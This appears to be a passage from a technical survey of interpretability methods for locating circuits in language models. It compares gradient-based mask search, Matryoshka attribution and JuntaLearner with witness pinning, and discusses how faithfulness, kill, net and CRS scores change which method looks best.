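Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search directly for the set of at most S components whose joint patch changes the output most. They give each component a mask m between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves it alone, 1 replaces its output with the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two:

patched output = (1 − m) × recomputed output + m × corrupted output

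Gradient descent can adjust all the masks at once, because the effect changes smoothly with them. The quantity to minimise is

1/(1 + effect) + λ₁ Σ m + λ₂ Σ m(1 − m)

The first term falls as the effect grows. The second penalises large sets, and the third penalises masks that are neither 0 nor 1. Yan and colleagues start every mask at 0.5 and gradually increase both penalties. They round the masks after each pass through the data and stop once S or fewer components remain.

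The masks' starting value matters when components are redundant. Under OR, partly patching M and N with masks m and n lowers the output by m × n, if the rule extends smoothly to values between 0 and 1, so the slope for m is n. In a clean run n is 0, so the slope is 0 and a gradient method gets no signal to select M. At the starting value of 0.5, the slope is 0.5, and the search can find both components.

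The table shows the effects Yan and colleagues achieved in GPT-2 small with a fifth of the heads, on two datasets of sentences that test gender bias. The greedy method adds one head at a time, testing every remaining head at each step.

| Method | Effect on WinoGender | Effect on Winobias | Minutes on Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.032 | 0.096 | 10.3 |
| Heads with the highest single scores | 0.041 | 0.111 | 1.5 |
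| Greedy | 0.045 | 0.116 | 68.4 |
| Gradient search | 0.044 | 0.115 | 2.6 |

The gradient search nearly matches the greedy search and is much faster. In GPT-2 medium on WinoGender, it was 229 times faster than the greedy search and 1.76 times faster than scoring heads one at a time. The gain over scoring heads individually is only 4% to 7% in the table, but these datasets leave little room for improvement. The prompts differ in one pronoun and the patches change only attention weights, a setting in which Vig and colleagues had found almost no interaction.

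Scoring heads individually did much worse in Llama-3.2-1B. On WinoGender, the effect fell from 0.450 with the top-scoring 10% of heads to 0.366 with the top 40%. The gradient search started lower, at 0.366, but reached 2.449.

The results for MLP neurons look much more dramatic but are harder to interpret. With up to 15% of GPT-2 small's neurons, the search reached an effect of 8,655 on sentences about professions, compared with 141 for the neurons with the highest individual scores. The effect is the proportional change in a ratio of probabilities, which exaggerates such differences. On a logarithmic scale, the two results are roughly 9.1 and 5.0.

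Both are also larger than the 112.3 that Vig and colleagues measured on this dataset when they patched all the neurons. Yan and colleagues report that about half of all heads and neurons shift the output in the opposite direction, so a subset that leaves out such neurons can have a larger effect than the full set. Their method finds the set that changes the output most, which may differ from the set that normally produces it.

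### Keeping a set and patching everything else

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train masks that keep k components and patch all the others. They adjust the components' scores so that the model's output still favors the right answer. They draw a new k at random for every training step, so a single run produces a ranking for circuits of every size.

Each component has a score s, and its mask is

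σ(s + c)

where σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the same c applies to every component. The method chooses c so that the masks add up to k. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. Every mask rises with k, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones like Russian dolls.

Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, the expected scores match a form of integrated gradients. With further training, the scores can reflect the effect of many components being missing together. The method ranked first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its average CPR, the benchmark's main faithfulness score, was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

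### Pinning later components

When a researcher noises a name mover, backups and negative name movers in later layers change their outputs and hide part of the damage. *Slaying the Hydra*, by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, describes a way to prevent this without knowing which heads are backups. It borrows the idea of a witness from the philosophy of causation. A witness is a later component that the researcher pins to its value in the starting run, like holding Billy's rock still while testing Suzy's. With M as the patched set and W as the witnesses, the noising effect becomes

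Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

The researcher rarely knows which witnesses to pin, so the method averages this effect over random choices of M and W. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the average the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE. The method can also average the denoising effect, with the witnesses pinned to their corrupted values.

The IOI circuit shows the difference that pinning makes.

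| Heads | Noising effect, nothing pinned | Noising effect with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backups appear about five times as important as the heads they back up without witnesses, but less important with them. Pinning also stops the negative name movers from reducing their suppression, so the increase from 0.14 to 1.16 does not measure the backups alone.

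Pinning can also hide components. In a chain where A feeds B and B feeds the output, pinning B to its clean value prevents noise in A from affecting the output. If a researcher pinned every later head, an induction head such as L5H5 would probably lose most of its score, since it influences the answer through other heads. Averaging over random witness sets reduces this problem because B is free in some of them.

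### Starting with large sets and shrinking them

Estimating WISE for every head would take many sampled sets per head, which is slow in a large model. JuntaLearner, the search method in the same paper, learns which sets are worth sampling. Each head has a score that determines how likely the method is to select it, and all the scores start equal. At each step the method:

1. adds random noise to the scores and selects the k highest heads, repeating this to get several sets
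2. patches each set on the same prompt pairs, with or without witnesses, and measures the output lost
3. uses gradients to raise the scores of heads that increase the loss

The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small and from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama-3.1-8B. A large set may contain both a head and its backup, in which case patching the set exposes their joint effect. The smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those merely selected alongside them. The method moves to the next size early if its top heads have stopped changing. It ranks heads by the gradients they received throughout training, after limiting the influence of any single step.

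Chance still plays a large part at the start, because a random set of 20 heads from GPT-2 small contains a given pair only about once in 54 draws. The odds of finding the pair improve if either head has an effect of its own that raises its score.

The number of runs depends on the training budget, not on the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head separately. But on GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, training was two to eight times slower than noising every head.

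### Kill, net and the circuit recognition score

Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do while the rest of the model is patched. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a measure of what the model loses without the circuit, which they call kill:

kill = output lost by patching the circuit / output lost by patching all candidates

The two measures can differ widely. In the IOI knockouts from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patching the circuit did more damage than patching every head, so kill is 4.75/3.68 = 1.29, while faithfulness is 1 − 1.44/3.68 = 0.61.

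A circuit can have a high kill score because it contains heads that the model needs for everything. The net score subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = kill on the target task − average kill on the other tasks

The kill on the target task counts as at most 1, and a negative kill on another task, which means performance improved, counts as zero. If patching a circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on its target task, 0.3 on a second task and −0.2 on a third, the net score is 0.9 − (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.75.

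Each measure gives a curve over circuit sizes, which the circuit recognition score (CRS) summarises in one number. CRS caps the curve at 1 and averages it on a logarithmic scale of size, so the step from 1 head to 2 counts as much as the step from 10 to 20. CPR uses a linear scale, which gives half the weight to sizes between half the model and the whole model. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking scores about 0.25 from that range.

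### Results on fifteen model-task pairs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words, and tracking which box holds an object. The table gives the average CRS.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
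| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head noising, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, ranked by signed effect | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Single-head noising, ranked by absolute effect | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, ranked by signed effect | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

At its default settings, JuntaLearner beats single-head noising by only 0.01 on both kill and net. Changing how the single-head scores are sorted makes a much larger difference. Ranking heads from most helpful to most harmful, instead of by absolute size, raises kill from 0.56 to 0.64. JuntaLearner has a clearer lead when tuned, but that result uses the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each model, task and measure, while single-head noising has nothing to tune.

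The averages also hide differences between models. On GPT-2 small, the default was within a few hundredths of signed single-head noising on nearly every task, even though that model's backups are the best documented. On Llama-3.1-8B, the default beat all the single-component and gradient baselines on all three measures, averaged over tasks.

The net score shows a weakness in signed EAP-IG that kill does not. On Qwen3, the method matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It selected many of the same heads for different tasks, so patching them did at least as much damage to other tasks as to the target task.

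Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard the shrinking set size as the clearest sign that sets matter, because it improved all three scores on all three models compared with training on single heads. They estimated these nine improvements with a statistical model fitted to their training runs. Each improvement was smaller than one standard deviation of the estimate, so their consistent direction is more persuasive than any single result.

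The evidence for pinning is weaker still. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, by about half a standard deviation each. On Qwen3 it improved net but reduced kill and faithfulness by more. The default configurations pin nothing, so their results aren't evidence for witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have no general explanation for when pinning helps. The chain problem may explain the losses, since pinning every later head removes credit from heads that work through others.

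### How the choice of summary changes the winner

Matryoshka attribution trains for faithfulness by patching everything outside a set, while JuntaLearner trains for kill by patching the set itself. Of the fifteen pairs, Matryoshka attribution had higher faithfulness on eight, while the JuntaLearner default had higher kill on twelve and higher net on thirteen.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared one untuned run of JuntaLearner with Arora and colleagues' released circuits on twelve model-task pairs from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. JuntaLearner did better on kill and net however the results were summarized, but which method did better on faithfulness depended on the summary used.

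| Summary of faithfulness | Treatment of circuits that outperform the model | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | Rewards them | Matryoshka attribution |
| CMD | Penalises them | JuntaLearner |
| CRS | Neither, because it caps the curve at 1 | Matryoshka attribution |

JuntaLearner did far better on CMD, the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1. Summed over the twelve pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution. Most of Matryoshka attribution's advantage on CPR came from circuits that outperformed the full model, presumably by leaving out components that oppose the right answer. It led on CRS because its faithfulness rose faster at small circuit sizes.

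A single pair of curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3 shows the same kind of reversal. The first circuit ranking recovered the behaviour with very few components. The second recovered nothing until it included about 1% of the components, then overshot. The second ranking scored higher on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) but lower on CRS (0.59 to 0.76).

Arora and colleagues had already criticised CPR for rewarding overshoot and giving small circuits too little weight. Their alternative, compactness, also uses a logarithmic scale, but it measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer, not by how much. Matryoshka attribution did best on CPR for every type of component they tested, but integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better on compactness.

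Neither compactness nor CRS penalises overshoot. A circuit with a faithfulness of 5 at every size would get a perfect CRS, although its logit difference would be far from the model's.
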